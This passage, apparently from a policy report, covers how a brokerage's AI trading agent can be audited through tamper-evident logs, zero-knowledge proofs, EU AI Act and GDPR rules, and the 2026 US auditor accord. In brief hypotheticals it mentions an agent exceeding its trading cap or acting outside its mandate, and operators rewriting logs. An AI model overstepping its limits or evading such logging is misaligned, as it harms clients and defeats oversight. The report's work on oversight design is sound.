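Software can implement a mathematically sound proof system incorrectly. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, for example, the prover computes the challenge with a hash that must include the prover's first message. If a programmer leaves that message out of the hash, a cheating prover can learn the challenge before choosing the message and forge a proof without knowing the secret.

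A machine-checked proof of the protocol, like FlashProve's, wouldn't detect this mistake, because the mistake is in the code. The proof checker also can't verify that its users stated the right theorem.

Proofs about the compiled program, like those for Bastion, close part of this gap, but so far only for small programs. For the brokerage, a second verifier written by a different team would be a cheaper safeguard. If the two verifiers give different results for the same proof, at least one of them is wrong, though a mistake in the specification could affect both.

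## What the law requires and allows

Even if the brokerage's attestations and proofs are sound, the law determines which records the firm must keep, when the regulator may see them, and whether a proof can replace them.

### The duty to keep logs

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and let its provider and users monitor it. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use such systems), respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

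Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. Article 15 requires defences against unauthorised third parties, but the brokerage isn't a third party to its own log. A firm could therefore probably comply with a log it can rewrite.

The brokerage's agent may not count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Placing share orders isn't on the list, though the agent could count as high-risk if it also judged whether clients were creditworthy enough to borrow money for trading. Financial law fills much of this gap. EU investment firms must keep data on all their orders for five years under Regulation (EU) No 600/2014, and US brokers must keep order records for at least three under the Securities and Exchange Commission's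 Rule 17a-4.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's logging duties, because technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

| Provisions | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Authorities' powers of access (Article 74) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and retention for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and retention for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

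Authorities can therefore already demand access to high-risk systems that don't yet have to keep logs. A system on the market before its compliance date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An agent whose developer replaces the model every few months could quickly lose this exemption if regulators consider a new model a significant change.

### Source code as a last resort

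The AI Act already contains a form of conditional access. What an authority may see depends on why it needs it:

| Material | Condition for access |
|---|---|
| Documentation and the data used to train and test the system | The authority needs it for its task |
| Automatic logs (Article 21) | The authority gives reasons, and the provider controls the logs |
| Source code | The authority gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient |

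An authority therefore has to test the system and read the documents before it can examine the source code, and it must keep what it learns confidential. But the Act doesn't require the operator to make its records unalterable beforehand, so an authority could meet every condition for seeing a log and still receive one that the operator has rewritten.

The 2026 amendment sets out a more detailed procedure for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can proceed in three ways:

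1. *A simple request.* The company doesn't have to answer, but the AI Office can fine it for a misleading answer.
2. *A binding decision.* The company has to answer, and it risks a fine if the answer is wrong or incomplete.
3. *An inspection.* Officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't demand the AI Office's case file.

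The AI Office can also order a company to retain data. It may use the data it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so it couldn't, for example, use a client's trading history in a tax case. A financial supervisor would normally oversee the brokerage's own high-risk systems.

### Keeping personal data and erasing it

Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Article 25 requires organisations to build this principle into their systems, taking account of the available technology and its cost. Both provisions favour range proofs over disclosing order amounts, and the brokerage could hardly argue that the proofs cost too much, because they are so quick to create. But data minimisation doesn't cancel a legal duty to hand over records.

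An audit record has to last, but Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. That right doesn't cover data that the law requires a firm to keep or that somebody needs for a legal claim, so a client who closes an account can't make the brokerage erase last month's orders. The conflict is harder to resolve for data that no law requires the firm to keep, such as a medical letter that the agent opened while looking for an account number. The brokerage can delete the letter's contents safely only if it has kept them outside the hash chain.

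The AI Act's rule on testing systems for bias is stricter still. A provider may use sensitive data, such as people's health or ethnicity, to look for bias in a high-risk system only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. It must document who accesses the data, give no other party access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under the same conditions. Read literally, these conditions also bar an outside auditor from seeing the data. To check the bias test, the auditor would need something like a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation of the program that ran it.

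### Does destroying the key count as erasure?

Suppose the brokerage encrypts each client's entries under a separate key. When it has to erase a client's data, it destroys the key instead of finding and deleting every encrypted copy in its backups. The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so it is unclear whether destroying the key counts.

The argument for treating destruction of the key as erasure is that nobody can read the data any more. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, and without the key there may be no such means. The US standards agency NIST also accepts "cryptographic erase" as a way to wipe storage devices, if the data was encrypted from the start and no copy of the key survives.

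The counterargument is that the encrypted data still exists, and someone may eventually break the encryption. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 make this argument harder to dismiss. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepted that making data practically inaccessible comes close to erasure in its effects, but said that it isn't erasure in the strict sense.

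Splitting the key makes its destruction harder to verify. If any two of three holders can recover the key, at least two must destroy their shares, and the client must trust that they kept no copies.

A Pedersen commitment is easier to defend because, if the brokerage destroys both the amount and the random number, nobody can ever recover the amount from the commitment alone. But a client's name or account number stored next to the commitment could still reveal that the client traded.

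The safest course is for the brokerage to delete the encrypted contents wherever possible and destroy the key, so that any copies it can't reach are unreadable. It should do this on a fixed schedule and stop when a complaint arrives. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

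### Cryptographic evidence that the law already recognises

Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 introduced digital identity wallets, apps that hold signed credentials. Under recital 14, member states should build privacy technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs into the wallets. With such a proof, a client could show the brokerage that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding. Article 5a is binding, and it requires *selective disclosure*, which lets the holder show some details and hide others.

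A wallet proof also has better source integrity than the brokerage's range proofs, because an outside issuer signs the date of birth, so the holder can't invent one. To give an order amount the same integrity, the exchange would have to sign it as the issuer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the wallets are meant for citizens, not agents.

Under the same regulation, courts must presume that the entries in a *qualified* electronic ledger, a type of tamper-evident record, are intact and in the right order unless someone shows otherwise. An older EU rule creates a similar presumption for the date on a qualified timestamp. "Qualified" means the service comes from a provider under official supervision. If the brokerage had such a provider timestamp its Merkle root, anyone who disputed the date would have to disprove it. These presumptions don't cover whether the entries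 are true or complete.

US federal courts have a narrower rule. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data, typically by comparing hashes, instead of testifying in court that the copy is authentic.

### Can a proof replace the records?

None of these laws entitles a firm to answer a demand for records with an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to give the Securities and Exchange Commission complete copies of their records. FINRA Rule 8210 allows the regulator's staff to inspect and copy them, and Article 74 of the AI Act refers to documentation, data and source code. The brokerage therefore must keep its records even if it can prove that every order complied.

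A regulator can still ask for less. Because Article 74 limits access to what the regulator needs, a firm could argue that a valid proof makes reading its clients' data unnecessary, though it is uncertain whether the regulator would agree. The firm would have a stronger case if the regulator had published a list of the predicates, chips and software measurements it accepts. A common format such as TRACE would make the evidence easier to process, but the regulator would still have to decide what to include on the list.

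### Outside auditors for American AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside audits when they signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors to receive the auditors' reports. The controls should also keep models from breaking into computer systems, which is close to what an audit of agents would examine. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

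The companies have since agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have no agreed minimum to test against for the first month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

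The reported commitments also don't specify which records the auditors may see, whether they can choose their own samples, or what they may publish. Each company can presumably negotiate these terms with the auditor it hires. The terms mattered in METR's investigation at OpenAI, where OpenAI chose the first transcripts and the period under investigation. A contract could guarantee better access than METR had, but an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract may be reluctant to insist on it.

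### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, in which Bengio and colleagues set out the ten principles for managing agents, has no legal force. Its section on auditability does divide the work more clearly than most laws:

- *Agent developers* should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also let users see what an agent did for them.
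- *Deployers* should make the logs tamper-evident, protect them, and set up alerts for suspicious entries.
- *Whoever coordinates several agents* should keep their records consistent across company boundaries.

The request for reasoning conflicts with Agent Flight Recorder, which leaves reasoning out, partly for privacy. As a compromise, the brokerage could store the reasoning under a separate key and open it only in serious cases. A rejected plan to exceed the cap isn't itself a violation, but it would help an investigator understand a later one.

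Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates the EU's requirements, since Article 12 of the AI Act explicitly requires only that logging be automatic. Their auditability principle also lets "authorised parties" verify an agent's actions, but it doesn't specify who authorises them or how much each party may see.

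### Who pays and who can check the evidence

The brokerage would spend little on computing for attestations and range proofs. Expert review costs far more, as the twelve-week audit of WhatsApp's system suggests. Small brokerages could share that expense by using the same cap-check program, since experts would have to review each version only once.

The European Union lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that breaks the rules, so the public pays when a company complies. British financial law offers a useful alternative for the brokerage. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can order a report on a firm and choose the expert who writes it, and the firm pays. This avoids the main weakness of the American accord, in which each company hires its own auditor.

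Anyone can run a program that checks a proof in milliseconds, but deciding whether the program checks the right thing requires expertise in cryptography, secure hardware and the trading rules. Few regulators are likely to employ experts in all three. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have staff with expertise in AI, data protection and cybersecurity, and the 2026 amendment lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors.

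Regulators could also rely on accredited laboratories, as the US government does for encryption products. The laboratories test each product against the FIPS 140 standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner validate the results. A similar scheme could approve cap-check programs and the software that verifies their proofs. The regulator would then only have to confirm that the brokerage used an approved version.

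### When a proof fails or the firm refuses

A failed proof doesn't establish that the brokerage broke a rule. A certificate may have expired, or an honest provider's model may have produced a different token from the integer version used in the proof. The regulator should give the brokerage a short, fixed time to produce a valid proof or open the entry concerned. If the entry shows an order for $37,000 and the exchange's record matches, the failure was technical. If the brokerage does neither by the deadline, the regulator should count the order as a violation unless the exchange's record shows otherwise.

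The AI Act's conditions for accessing source code could support the same sequence. A failed proof could help an authority show that its other checks were insufficient and that it needs to read the code.

The penalty for refusing an audit must be at least as severe as the penalty for failing one. If the fine is $1 million for breaking the cap and $100,000 for refusing to answer, a firm that broke the cap will refuse. The AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies with a binding decision. FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't supply information under Rule 8210. The American accord is voluntary, so a company that withholds a record from its auditor may face no more than an unfavourable report to its own board.

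If the agent did exceed the cap, somebody may also have to compensate the client. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and note that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. An agent has no legal personality, so the client would have to claim against a company, most obviously the brokerage. The brokerage might then blame the model's provider or the supplier of a tool, and would need records showing which of them caused the error. Many firms couldn't even show which agent acted, because their agents share access keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents this way.
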